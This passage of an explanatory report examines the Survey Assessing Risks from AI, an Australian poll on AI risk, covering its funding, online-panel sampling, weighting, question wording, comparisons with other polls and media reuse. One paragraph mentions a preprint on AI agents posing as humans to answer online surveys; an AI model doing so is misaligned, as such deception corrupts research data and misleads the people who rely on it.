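# The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA): Its Methods, Reception and Use in Australian Policy Debate

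## What the survey is, who ran it and why

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) measures Australian adults' views on the risks of artificial intelligence and on what their government should do about them. Researchers at The University of Queensland (UQ) and Ready Research, a behavioural science group, ran it in early 2024 and again in 2025. Its best-known result is the title of Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*. How far readers can rely on that figure depends on who answered, how the researchers turned the answers into a national estimate, what exactly people agreed with, and how closely later users have kept to the wording.

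The SARA team took the idea for the 80% question from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. It called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Well-known AI scientists and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The team reported how many Australians agreed with the signatories. In their article, though, Noetel and colleagues described the 80% as agreement about "catastrophic risks", and their title shortens this to "AI risk". Extinction is the extreme case of a catastrophe, so someone could well agree with one of the three phrases and hesitate over another.

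### Two waves

The researchers surveyed 1,141 adults living in Australia for the first wave, SARA 2024, between 18 January and 5 February 2024. Respondents came from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and the team adjusted the results to match the census. The second wave, SARA 2025, had 933 respondents. Its technical report is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Neither that notice nor the lead researcher's article presenting the results, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), gives the fieldwork dates.

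Some of the 2025 figures were public before either piece appeared. Australians for AI Safety's press release *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) came out on 25 November, a day before the date on the technical report. It cited "a University of Queensland survey" from the same month, in which 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. The release does not name SARA, but the percentage matches the one Noetel gave for SARA 2025 two months later.

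The figure "80% of Australians" is also ambiguous when quoted on its own. The global-priority result is from 2024, but in 2025 the team also reported that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe. Checking a quoted figure therefore starts with identifying the year and the question.

### The researchers

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland (UQ), leads the project. Australians for AI Safety credited him with leading the 2025 survey, and he writes in his UQ staff biography, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, that his team built SARA. He also calls it the largest study of how Australians perceive AI. That is the team's own description of a survey whose two waves drew 2,074 responses in total.

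His co-authors on the 2024 article were Alexander Saeri, then a research project manager at UQ, and Jess Graham, a research officer there. By late 2025 Saeri was also directing the AI Risk Initiative at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) announced a study in which the three and two MIT FutureTech researchers had collected experts' judgements about AI risk anonymously over three rounds.

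The two organisations on the survey's cover, UQ and Ready Research, overlap, so neither is a fully independent check on the other. Noetel heads the academic arm of Ready Research, which is based at UQ. A separate team under the same name does consulting. Ready Research says its purpose is to apply behavioural science to the world's most pressing problems, and it lists reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) among its current aims.

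Public articles about SARA name Noetel, Saeri and Graham but not Emily Grundy, another researcher whom some readers will associate with the survey. Only the author lists of the two technical reports could establish whether she took part. Her connection with the group is otherwise well documented. Her own forum profile lists positions at Ready Research and BehaviourWorks Australia, at Monash University. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI hazards, lists her third among its ten authors, who also include Graham and Noetel. She has also given a talk on what Australians think about global catastrophic risks, a subject close enough to SARA's to explain a mix-up. The talk used an earlier survey about behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic.

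### The policy setting

In 2023 the Australian Government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI and asked for comment. Noetel and colleagues counted more than 500 replies from people and organisations. They wrote about biased decisions, misinformation eroding trust in democratic institutions, and inequality if AI puts people out of work. Some raised the possibility of a global catastrophe or human extinction. People who write submissions usually have a stake or a strong opinion, so their views are weak evidence of what the other 20 million adults think. A population survey can help to measure those wider views.

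The government's answer to the consultation, its interim response, came out in January 2024. It had several parts:

- stronger versions of existing laws, especially on privacy, online safety and misinformation
- a voluntary AI Safety Standard
- voluntary labelling or watermarking of AI-generated material
- an advisory body
- planned mandatory safeguards for "legitimate, high-risk settings", where harm might be hard or impossible to reverse, and for frontier and general-purpose models, the most capable and widely usable systems

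The dates matter here. The interim response was already the subject of The Conversation's *Australians Are Concerned About AI* (2024) on 17 January, and the first SARA respondents answered on 18 January. Few of them can have read the government's plans. SARA 2024 therefore measured general attitudes at about the time of the interim response, and the researchers compared the two afterwards. It was no referendum on the plan. (The Conversation article also cites a figure of 69% of Australians expressing concern. That came from an earlier survey and is not a SARA result.)

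The researchers publicly drew a sharper contrast with government policy than the documents warrant. In an article, Noetel and colleagues wrote that Australians support a "regulation-first approach", in contrast with the government's "targeted and voluntary approach". They mentioned the voluntary standard, the voluntary labels and the advisory body, but left out the mandatory safeguards, which the team had discussed in its longer summary of the results. Someone who knew the government's interim response only from the article would think it had ruled out compulsory measures. There is still a real difference between planning safeguards for high-risk settings and setting up a new regulator, which most respondents favoured.

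By the second wave, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, was arguing that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort", and ministers had just announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. In response to the Commission, Noetel used the 2025 results to argue that distrust of AI companies holds back adoption more than regulation would.

### "Evidence for action"

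The researchers said they ran SARA to generate "evidence for action", meaning findings that would help governments and companies make the choices needed for safer AI. When they wrote up the first wave, they accompanied the percentages with statements of what the government "must" do, such as build its capacity to govern advanced AI and consider a wider range of risks. The 2024 article ends with seven proposals, including a dedicated regulator, independent audits of high-risk systems and an AI safety lab.

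Policy researchers often use survey findings to argue for policies, and there is nothing improper in that, but readers have to separate the findings from the arguments. SARA found that Australians worry more about cyber attacks than about biased decisions, a result that a better survey could overturn. The argument that the government should therefore pay more attention to cyber attacks also assumes that public concern should steer regulation. A minister could accept every number in SARA and still prefer to begin with harms that are already happening, or with those that existing law can reach. Someone who distrusts the survey could also support all seven proposals for other reasons.

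### Funding and the researchers' interest

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for SARA 2024. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank catastrophe from AI among the world's most serious problems. The fund belongs to this movement, but it is not an AI safety lobby. Around the same time it also funded a model comparing the cost-effectiveness of different causes and a survey of the movement, and in early 2024 it was leaning towards work that favours no particular cause.

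Noetel did not name the funder of SARA 2025 in his article, and neither did the University of Queensland in its notice, so it is unclear whether the same fund paid again.

In his forum biography, Noetel describes his mission as reducing the worst risks from advanced AI. He is also chair and director of Effective Altruism Australia. His University of Queensland research profile lists "Reducing catastrophic risks from AI" among his interests and describes SARA as a way to track public attitudes and build evidence that policymakers can use. The money for the 2024 wave came from the effective altruism movement, in which Noetel, the lead researcher, holds office. The survey's most quoted result also supports the cause he works for.

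Researchers' interests can shape a survey even if nobody makes up any answers, because a survey involves many small choices, and honest people make them in line with what they already find important. Researchers who study human extinction will ask about it, include it in a list of priorities, and lead with it when enough people choose it. Labour economists with the same budget and respondents might have asked mostly about jobs and reported a different public mood.

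Other surveys in the field have faced the same suspicion. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in Scientific American, argued that a survey of 2,778 AI researchers may have tilted towards an alarmist view. This criticism bears on how the SARA team presents its case, because Noetel and colleagues relied on that survey and two others when they wrote that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They called the idea of an AI catastrophe "heavily contested" but raised no doubts about the surveys. The criticism is not evidence about SARA itself, which had different authors and surveyed the general public.

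An early reader of the 2024 results worried that SARA's questions might have led people to express more concern than they feel, since the answers were so close to the views of specialists in existential risk. One of the researchers replied that he was not very surprised by the answers, because liking a technology does not necessarily contradict wanting the government to keep people safe from it. But he conceded that he did not know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had made the trade-offs plainer, and he asked for suggestions. The 2025 questionnaire includes explicit trade-offs, such as the one between delay and risk.

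UQ's research ethics office reviewed and approved the 2024 project, but this counts only slightly in the survey's favour. Ethics review mainly protects participants, through consent, privacy and freedom from harm, so a committee can still approve a biased questionnaire.

More importantly, the team published results its critics could use. Four in ten respondents supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it, and the public split evenly on whether AI will do more good or more harm. A team that wanted to cause alarm would have had reason to leave those results out. The result on a national AI regulator also has some outside support. The researchers cite a 2020 Monash University survey as evidence that support for a regulator was high years before SARA, and before ChatGPT. The Monash survey does not support the 80% figure, which is based on a sentence written after 2020.

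The team also disclosed its funder in its summary of the 2024 results and published a technical report for each wave. But the copies of the 2024 article that UQ and the news site Phys.org republished carry no funding statement. In 2024 one of the researchers said that the data and code would go online soon. He added that the whole analysis was in R, a free statistical programming language, and that the project had taken three people about two weeks of full-time work. With the data and code, an outsider could redo the weighting under different assumptions and see how much the 80% figure changes.

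## How respondents were recruited and the answers weighted

For the 2024 figures, the team recruited people from the panel of the Online Research Unit, a market research company, and surveyed them on Qualtrics, a commercial survey platform. It used quota sampling, taking people until each gender, age group and state or territory had its set number. It then weighted the answers to estimate national percentages, using multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) and 2021 Census information on sex, age, state or territory, and education.

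The quotas did not include education, so the team relied on the weighting to correct any excess of graduates in the sample.

In its summary of the 2024 results, the team did not report how many people it excluded or whether it used attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that catch people who click without reading. It also did not say whether the quotas interlocked. Interlocking quotas set targets for combinations of traits, such as a set number of Queensland women aged 18 to 24. With a separate quota for each trait, a company could fill the young places mostly with women and the older places mostly with men, and still meet every target.

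Much less is public about SARA 2025. Noetel's article gave the number of respondents but not the panel, quotas or weighting, and the University of Queensland notice refers readers to the technical report. These accounts confirm only that the sample shrank by 208 people. The technical report is needed to support any claim that the second wave used "the same method".

### Who joins an online panel

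The most useful Australian evidence on panels comes from Pennay, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)*. They put largely the same questionnaire to eight samples of adults in late 2022. Four came from opt-in online panels, which people volunteer to join, and four were recruited randomly, for example through randomly generated mobile phone numbers.

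The opt-in companies found their members through advertising and social media, and some also used loyalty programmes or referrals. One valued a completed survey at about $1, according to the Social Research Centre's *Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods* (2024), the technical report on the same project. At each of the two companies that could supply completion rates, fewer than one in ten invited members finished the survey. The median opt-in respondent took 7.1 minutes to answer the questions common to all the samples, compared with 9.3 minutes for online respondents from a randomly recruited panel. The faster times could reflect practice or carelessness. Pennay and colleagues identify the companies only by number, so their results don't show how the Online Research Unit performed.

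### How MRP works

Poststratification, the "P" in MRP, multiplies the percentage for each group by the group's share of the population and adds up the results. Suppose that 60% of a sample are graduates, and that 75% of the graduates and 85% of the non-graduates agree with some statement. The raw result is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 85 = 79%. If only 30% of the population are graduates, the poststratified result is 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 85 = 82%.

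Weighting two groups doesn't require a model, but SARA 2024 used four characteristics, which produce many more groups. For example, two sexes, six age bands, eight states and territories and three levels of education (the bands here are invented) would make 288 groups, with about four respondents each. Some groups would be empty. In others, all three respondents might agree, but that would be too few people to conclude that 100% of such Australians do.

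Multilevel regression deals with this by estimating each group's percentage partly from its own members' answers and partly from those of similar people. If all three young Tasmanian graduates in the sample agree, the estimate for their group also depends on how other Tasmanians, other young people and other graduates answered, and might be 81% rather than 100%. The fewer respondents a group has, the more its estimate depends on other people's answers. Each group's estimate is then weighted by the group's share of the population in the census, as in the example with graduates.

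### What weighting cannot repair

MRP assumes that panel members answer as other people in the same group would. Suppose instead that the share who are worried is 5 points higher among panel members than in each group as a whole. The true figures are then 70% for graduates and 80% for non-graduates, and the true national figure is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77%, but the survey estimate is still 82%. Census data cannot reveal this error because the census does not measure worry about AI.

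Weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose 75% of both graduates and non-graduates in the population are worried. The panel's graduates match that figure, but 85% of its non-graduates are worried. The raw estimate of 79% is then 4 points too high, and the weighted estimate of 82% is 7 points too high, because weighting gives the unrepresentative non-graduates more influence.

Nobody knows the size or direction of this error for SARA. People who care about public issues may be more likely to answer surveys, which could raise the measured level of concern. But people who fill in online questionnaires for points are probably more at ease with technology than people who avoid the internet, which could lower it.

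### Sampling error

The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For 80% of 1,141 people it is about 2.3 percentage points either way, and for 50% of 933 people it is about 3.2.

The margin-of-error formula measures only the error from random sampling, so it assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection. SARA used an opt-in panel, where people who never signed up had no chance of selection, so its margin of 2.3 points is better read as a minimum. The *2025 Report* (2025) of the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, justifies its own poll's margin of error on the ground that the Social Research Centre recruited the panel's members at random.

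Weighting usually makes survey estimates less precise because it counts some respondents more than others. According to YouGov's *Long Methodology Statement* (2025), an Australian online poll of 1,500 people had an effective sample of 893 after weighting. If SARA 2024 had lost precision in the same proportion, its margin of error would have risen from 2.3 points to 3.0.

The team calculated its 2024 confidence intervals from the MRP model rather than the simple formula. These intervals combine the model's uncertainty about each group. They can be narrower than the formula would give, because the model estimates each group partly from other groups' answers, or wider, where a large part of the population has few respondents. Like the formula, they don't account for differences between panel members and everyone else. In the example where the truth is 77%, a survey of 100,000 panel members would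 give a very narrow interval around 82% that excludes the true value.

### What "nationally representative" means

Noetel and colleagues called their 1,141 respondents "a nationally representative sample". The sample was filled using quotas for gender, age group and state or territory, so "representative" means that it resembles the country on those characteristics, not that every Australian could have been chosen.

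The industry also uses the phrase "nationally representative" loosely. When Pennay and colleagues asked the panel companies for such a survey, they deliberately did not say how to achieve it. Two companies reported quotas on age, gender and location, and the other two did not disclose which characteristics they had used. Two set only "soft" quotas, which they were allowed to miss. SARA's summary is more informative because it names the panel and the quota variables.

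An online survey leaves out people who are offline. The Lowy Institute's poll interviews them by telephone, although they made up only 1% of its respondents in 2025. It also weights answers by whether people speak a language other than English at home, which SARA did not do in 2024. People with little English are unlikely to join a panel that sends them questionnaires in English. If the migrants who do join are more fluent than those who don't, weighting by language corrects only part of the bias.

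People who dislike surveys are hard to reach by any method. The Lowy Institute's response rate was 2.6%, after allowing for refusals at recruitment and for panel members who later left. Pennay and colleagues concede that single-digit response rates undermine the theory behind random sampling. Both methods are therefore imperfect, and testing is needed to establish how much better random sampling is.

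### How accurate weighted panels are

Researchers can test a survey's accuracy by asking about things for which good official figures exist, such as smoking, and comparing the results with those figures. Pennay and colleagues report an Australian comparison from 2015, with one random sample added in 2017. The figures below are average errors after weighting, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

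| | Four random samples | Five opt-in panels |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics not used in the weighting | 5.0–5.9 | 4.3–6.3 |
| Substantive questions | 3.6–4.6 | 6.8–10.9 |
| All questions together | 4.8–5.2 | 6.0–7.2 |

The opt-in panels did about as well as the random samples on demographics, but even the best opt-in panel did worse than every random sample on the substantive questions. As in the invented example, a panel can match the country's demographics and still give different answers from the country as a whole.

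By 2022 the gap seemed to have narrowed. Pennay and colleagues found the opt-in panels "generally less accurate, but sometimes only slightly so", as well as cheaper and quicker. Results still varied more among the opt-in panels than among the random samples, and weighting sometimes increased the opt-in panels' errors. The Social Research Centre, which carried out and largely paid for the study, owns the randomly recruited panel it tested, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. But Pennay and colleagues cite an international review of 25 comparisons that also found random samples more accurate.

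None of this measures SARA's own error, because there is no official figure for worry about AI, but it does suggest which results are robust. If the 80% who called AI risk a global priority were overstated by 11 points, roughly the worst average error in the table, the true figure would still be 69%. The error on a single question can be larger than a panel's average, but it would have to reach 30 points to erase the majority. Results near 50% are much less robust. In the 2025 wave, according to Noetel's article of January 2026, half of Australians would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. An error of 5 points could turn that half into a clear majority or a clear minority.

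A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct for who chooses to respond. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) drew on 3,543 replies to a text-message survey, more than both SARA waves combined, but it still missed people who ignore text messages from pollsters.

### When a change between waves is a change of opinion

A difference between SARA 2024 and SARA 2025 suggests a change in opinion only if it is larger than chance would be likely to produce between two samples. By the simple formula, that takes a change of about 3.5 percentage points for a result near 80% in both waves, and about 4.3 points for one near 50%. Weighting raises both thresholds.

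Comparing years also requires the same wording and method. If a panel overstates worry by 5 points in both years, the measured change is still right, even though both levels are wrong. But if the team switched from that panel to one without the bias, the result would fall from 82% to 77% without anybody changing their mind. The Lowy Institute made a smaller change in 2025, when it adjusted its sampling to account for how people had voted, and it warned that this might have shifted results closely tied to political leaning.

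The later wave's respondents may also have included AI agents, which researchers now worry are filling in online surveys while posing as people. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a preprint, describes tests that distinguished verified humans from three such agents, and applies those tests to surveys on seven platforms. The missing details about SARA's quality checks therefore matter more for the later wave, although the preprint is not evidence that agents answered SARA.

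The team's public articles on the two waves have no question in common, so they so far provide little basis for identifying a trend. The two most similar questions proposed delays of different lengths and for different reasons, so their results do not necessarily show that opinion hardened. In 2024, two-thirds supported a six-month pause to let regulators catch up, while in 2025, 80% supported a ten-year delay in return for a tenfold cut in catastrophic risk.

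Surveys that repeated a question give better evidence of a trend. Roy Morgan found that 65% of Australians thought AI creates more problems than it solves in October 2025, up 8 points since 2023. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that the share who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits in Lowy Institute polls rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026 and 65% that November. The last one-point increase is too small to mean anything, but the rise since 2024 is well beyond sampling error for polls of the Lowy Institute's usual size. Based on these polls rather than SARA, concern about AI has probably grown in Australia since the first SARA wave.

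Comparing figures from different organisations is riskier still. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published in February, reported that 46% think the risks outweigh the benefits. The Lowy Institute got 64% a month later. Opinion did not move 18 points in a few weeks, so most of the gap must come from how the two surveys chose their respondents or asked the question.

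## What the questions asked and what the answers can show

The researchers mostly paraphrase SARA's questions in their articles and summary. Anyone who needs the exact wording, or needs to know whether people could answer "don't know", needs the technical reports. The table gives the main questions as the team describes them. The 2024 results come from Noetel and colleagues and the team's longer summary, and the 2025 results come from Noetel.

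| Wave | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | How concerned are you about each of 14 possible harms from AI? | Most concern: AI that is unsafe, untrustworthy and not aligned with human values. Least: surveillance and biased decisions |
| 2024 | Which three things should the Australian Government put first on AI? | Preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came top |
| 2024 | Should preventing extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | 80% agreed |
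| 2024 | Should a new body regulate AI, as the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines? | 86% in favour |
| 2024 | Should AI development pause for six months so that regulators can catch up? | Two-thirds in favour |
| 2024 | How likely are various causes of human extinction? | AI came third, after nuclear war and climate change. About one in three thought it at least "moderately likely" within 50 years |
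| 2025 | How safe should AI be, compared with commercial aviation? | 94%: as safe or safer |
| 2025 | Are you more worried about too little regulation or too much? | 74% too little, 26% too much |
| 2025 | Should government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% managing risks |
| 2025 | Would you support a 10-year delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% in favour |

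### Harms and priorities

The harm that worried people most in 2024, AI that is unsafe and untrustworthy, was also one of the broadest on the list. Someone who fears bad medical advice from a chatbot and someone who fears machines taking over could both say they were concerned about it. A narrower item, such as biased decisions, covers fewer kinds of worry.

Another survey produced nearly the opposite order. In January 2026 the Safe AI Campaign asked 2,010 adults about 17 concerns. "Data privacy breaches and surveillance" came third, with 82% very or moderately concerned. The risk of AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it" came second from bottom, with 68%. The word "conscious" may have lowered that score among people who worry about control but think conscious machines are science fiction. Data breaches already happen, and pairing them with surveillance probably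 raised the privacy item's score.

The campaign also let people name AI's biggest risk in their own words. Job losses came first (22%), followed by misinformation and privacy (15% each). Loss of control got 10% and bias 2%. These answers give some support to SARA's low ranking for bias, but its low ranking for surveillance seems to depend more on the list of risks it offered.

Asking people to choose three government priorities is more informative than asking how concerned they are, because choosing one option leaves less room for others. But the top option was again broad, and hardly anyone favours dangerous outcomes. Preventing human extinction was a separate option and ranked lower. At least one in four people chose it, and the same was true of safety audits, company liability, fewer job losses and labels on AI-generated content. The team's summary does not give a percentage for the top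 option, so it may not have had majority support.

These are also priorities within AI policy, which most people seldom think about. In a survey for *AI* (2025), a report by the Australian philanthropic organisation Minderoo Foundation, 2,004 adults named the key issue facing the country in one word, and only one mentioned AI.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

People can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority without expecting extinction, just as they insure their houses against fires they don't expect. About one in three SARA respondents thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, nearly half of all adults must have agreed while thinking extinction less likely than that. The 80% agreement is therefore a poor measure of how many Australians think AI will kill everyone.

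Large differences in people's estimates of AI risk also show up only weakly in their answers to the priority question. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction that Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, but agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. However, these people had chosen to attend, and their agreement was already too high to rise much.

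Respondents may also have agreed because well-known people did. The team's summary describes the 80% as agreeing with AI experts, technology leaders and world political leaders, but doesn't specify whether the questionnaire mentioned these people. If it did, part of the result measures trust in the signatories. That trust is reasonable, since most people rely on experts about vaccines too, but the public's agreement would then add little independent support to the experts' view. The team could measure the effect by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

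### How likely people think extinction is

"Moderately likely" has no fixed meaning, so one respondent might use it for a 5% chance and another for 40%. The ranking of causes avoids that problem but gives only an order, so a person could rank AI third and still think it very unlikely to end humanity.

Roy Morgan used a blunter question in October 2025, asking whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter of respondents answered yes and three-quarters no. Even a one-in-a-million chance is literally a risk, so most of those who answered no probably took the question to mean a serious chance. Two months earlier, 59% of respondents to the Minderoo Foundation survey had agreed that "AI is an existential threat to humankind". That statement has no time limit, and people often use "existential threat" loosely.

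| Survey | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SARA 2024 | Preventing extinction from AI as a global priority | 80% agreed |
| Minderoo Foundation, August 2025 | AI as "an existential threat to humankind" | 59% agreed |
| SARA 2024 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | About 33% said at least moderately likely |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | A risk of extinction from AI within 20 years | 25% said yes |
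| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | The biggest risk of AI, in people's own words | 10% named loss of control |

Roy Morgan and SARA asked different questions, so Roy Morgan's 25% does not refute SARA's 80%. The 25% is closer to SARA's one in three, and the shorter period in Roy Morgan's question could explain the remaining gap. Roy Morgan's figure had risen from 20% in its *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023). Roy Morgan ran the 2023 poll with the Campaign for AI Safety and included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom it left out in 2025, so the samples differ slightly.

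### Speculative risks and present harms

Some researchers object to asking for these judgements at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the SARA team cited. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In mid-2024, they instead asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% gave answers about existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

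The 3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone whose main worry is misinformation may also take extinction seriously. No worry got more than 11%, and "alignment and control" was a separate category with 4%. Katja Grace, who leads the criticised survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and puts its response rate at 15%, against 4% for O'Donovan's. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that matches the share of invited researchers who started the questionnaire, and only about 4% gave usable replies.

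The objection is partly unfair to SARA, because the 2024 list included bias, surveillance and job losses. It has more force against using a national percentage to measure how serious a risk is. Biased decisions fall mostly on minorities, so the majority may worry little about them however serious they are. A low ranking in SARA is therefore a poor reason for a government to treat discrimination as a minor problem.

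### Agreeing with whatever is on offer

Acquiescence is people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The Minderoo Foundation's survey suggests how much it could affect answers to questions about AI. When the survey presented a stronger government role in overseeing AI as a single statement, 81% agreed. When the same people chose between two opposing statements, 59% preferred heavy regulation and 31% preferred the view that government involvement would stifle AI's benefits. Acquiescence probably explains some of the 22-point difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because "heavy" regulation is a stronger demand than a bigger role in oversight.

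One remedy is to reverse the statement for half the sample. Roy Morgan did this when it asked whether AI creates more problems than it solves, but not when it asked about extinction. The SARA team does not mention any reversed statements in its public accounts.

In the Minderoo Foundation survey, which is more recent than the 2020 Monash survey, 79% of respondents also supported an independent AI oversight body. But each of the 15 measures listed had at least 76% support, and respondents could support them all without giving anything up. SARA's comparison with the medicines regulator gave respondents a familiar model, but they were not asked whether they would rather strengthen existing agencies, which is a real alternative. The 86% support for a regulator in SARA therefore does not show which they would prefer.

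The team also asked a related question, whether Australia should lead international efforts on AI, but its accounts of the answers differ. Noetel and colleagues reported that nine in ten people said yes, while the figure in the longer summary is eight in ten.

The question about the six-month pause included a reason to support it, which was to let regulators catch up. Public accounts of the question mention no drawbacks. Someone who said yes may not have considered how a pause would affect Australian companies, or whether other countries would join it.

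### Opinions formed during the survey

Many people probably have no settled view when they are asked these questions. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) found that in January 2026 only 9% of Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading a little about them, 57% thought the institute would be effective and 54% thought the plan would be, so most of these people must have formed their opinions during the survey.

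Earlier questions can also change later answers. The Minderoo Foundation survey asked about regulation twice, the second time after respondents had gone through more material on AI, and support for strict rules rose from 28% to 35%. The SARA team's articles do not give the order of its questions, but if respondents rated the 14 possible harms before they saw the extinction statement, the list may have raised agreement with it.

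A recently formed opinion can still rest on long-held values, such as caution or distrust of large companies. But it is less useful for predicting how people would respond to a campaign against the policy, in which industry warned about lost jobs and ministers disagreed in public.

### Forced choices

Respondents to SARA 2025 had to choose one of two answers, with no "about right" option, so the 74% and 26% add up to 100. The split shows which way people lean but not how strongly.

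The Safe AI Campaign's results separate first choices from leanings. Offered three approaches, 36% of people chose strict rules, 53% a balanced approach and 5% minimal rules. Those who chose balance then got a follow-up question about which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Adding their answers raised support for strict rules to 69% and for minimal rules to 22%. So 33 of the 69 percentage points for strict rules came from people who had first chosen balance.

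The wording behind the three-way result also favoured balance. The campaign described balance as "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation", which sounds as if it has no drawbacks, while strict rules came with a stated drawback, slower innovation. More people might have chosen strict rules if balance had come with one too.

SARA's 74% would probably have been lower if the question had offered a middle option. The direction of the result looks more reliable, because more people chose strict rules than minimal rules both in the campaign's first question and among those who had first taken a middle position.

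Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder for respondents to agree with everything. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, not including Australia. After reading about AI's benefits and risks, each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed regulations. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Averaging over many pairs let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected respondents' choices.

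Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. It implies that about 60% chose safety when the aims differed. In answer to SARA's direct question, 72% chose managing risks. Some of the difference must come from which countries were surveyed, since the preference for safety was weak in India and China and strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents comparing proposals also had other features to consider, as they would with a real law.

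The method has its own limits, since each feature had only two versions and none had a price attached. Lundgren and Tallberg also recruited through an online panel, so the experiment doesn't solve the problem of selection bias.

### Trade-offs and small probabilities

In the reported result of SARA 2025's aviation question, "expect" must mean something like "demand", because few respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe. Respondents did not have to give anything up in return for safety, and few people would ask for a technology less safe than flying, whatever they thought of AI. It is also unclear what the standard would mean in practice, because aviation has a risk of death per flight and AI has no natural equivalent of a flight. The same problem affects Noetel's claim that AI is "4,000 times" riskier.

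The question about a ten-year delay is better, and it is relevant to the exchange that followed the 2024 results. The reader who thought the survey had drawn out too much concern also thought the answers implied a chance of extinction above 5%. One of the researchers had pointed out that members of the public gave about 5% for AI in surveys connected with an earlier forecasting tournament. He added that most people, himself included, are bad at calibrating probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. That is a reasonable defence of the respondents, but it also weakens the finding that one in three thought extinction at least moderately likely. If people can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 5% one, we can learn little from their answers about how large they think the risk is.

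By 2025 the question gave respondents the risk, 5% without a delay and 0.5% with one, instead of asking them to estimate it. The 5% figure falls within the range of estimates of catastrophe from the experts Noetel cites, which run from 2% to 25%. But both figures are in the range that the researcher had described as hard to judge, so respondents may have understood little more than "high" and "low".

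Giving random groups different numbers could test whether the probabilities affected people's answers. If a delay that cut the risk from 5% to 4% got nearly as much support as one that cut it to 0.5%, the probabilities would have had little effect. Noetel reports that even a 50-year delay had majority support. He does not give the percentage, which would show how much people reacted to the length of the delay. His article has no similar comparison for the size of the risk.

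Respondents also had to assume that the risk is 5% and that waiting would cut it tenfold, and both claims are disputed. The 80% who said yes were making a value judgment about what they would give up for that much safety. Someone who thinks the true risk is close to zero, or who expects other countries to carry on regardless, could honestly say yes and still oppose a delay in practice.

Another 2025 question offered large gains in return for a 1% risk of catastrophe, and only half refused. Because the risk was lower as well, it's impossible to tell how much of the drop from 80% came from naming the benefits. The 2025 questions therefore address part of the reader's criticism by making people consider a trade-off, but they don't show which part of it changed people's answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's method could show this in Australia, using proposals that vary the length of the delay, the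 reduction in risk and the benefits lost.

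## How advocates, media and politicians used the results

SARA came too late to be cited in the government's 2023 consultation on AI. The consultation ran in the middle of that year and drew 510 submissions, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a Senate committee's final report. SARA's first respondents answered in January 2024, and the researchers were the first to use the answers, in an article that March.

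### The researchers' article and its copies

The Conversation publishes articles by academics for general readers and lets other outlets republish them. Phys.org, two University of Queensland publications and Startup Daily, a business news site, all carried its SARA article, so the 80% figure on these five websites comes from one source. The republished article also spread the phrase "catastrophic risks", which the researchers used in place of extinction.

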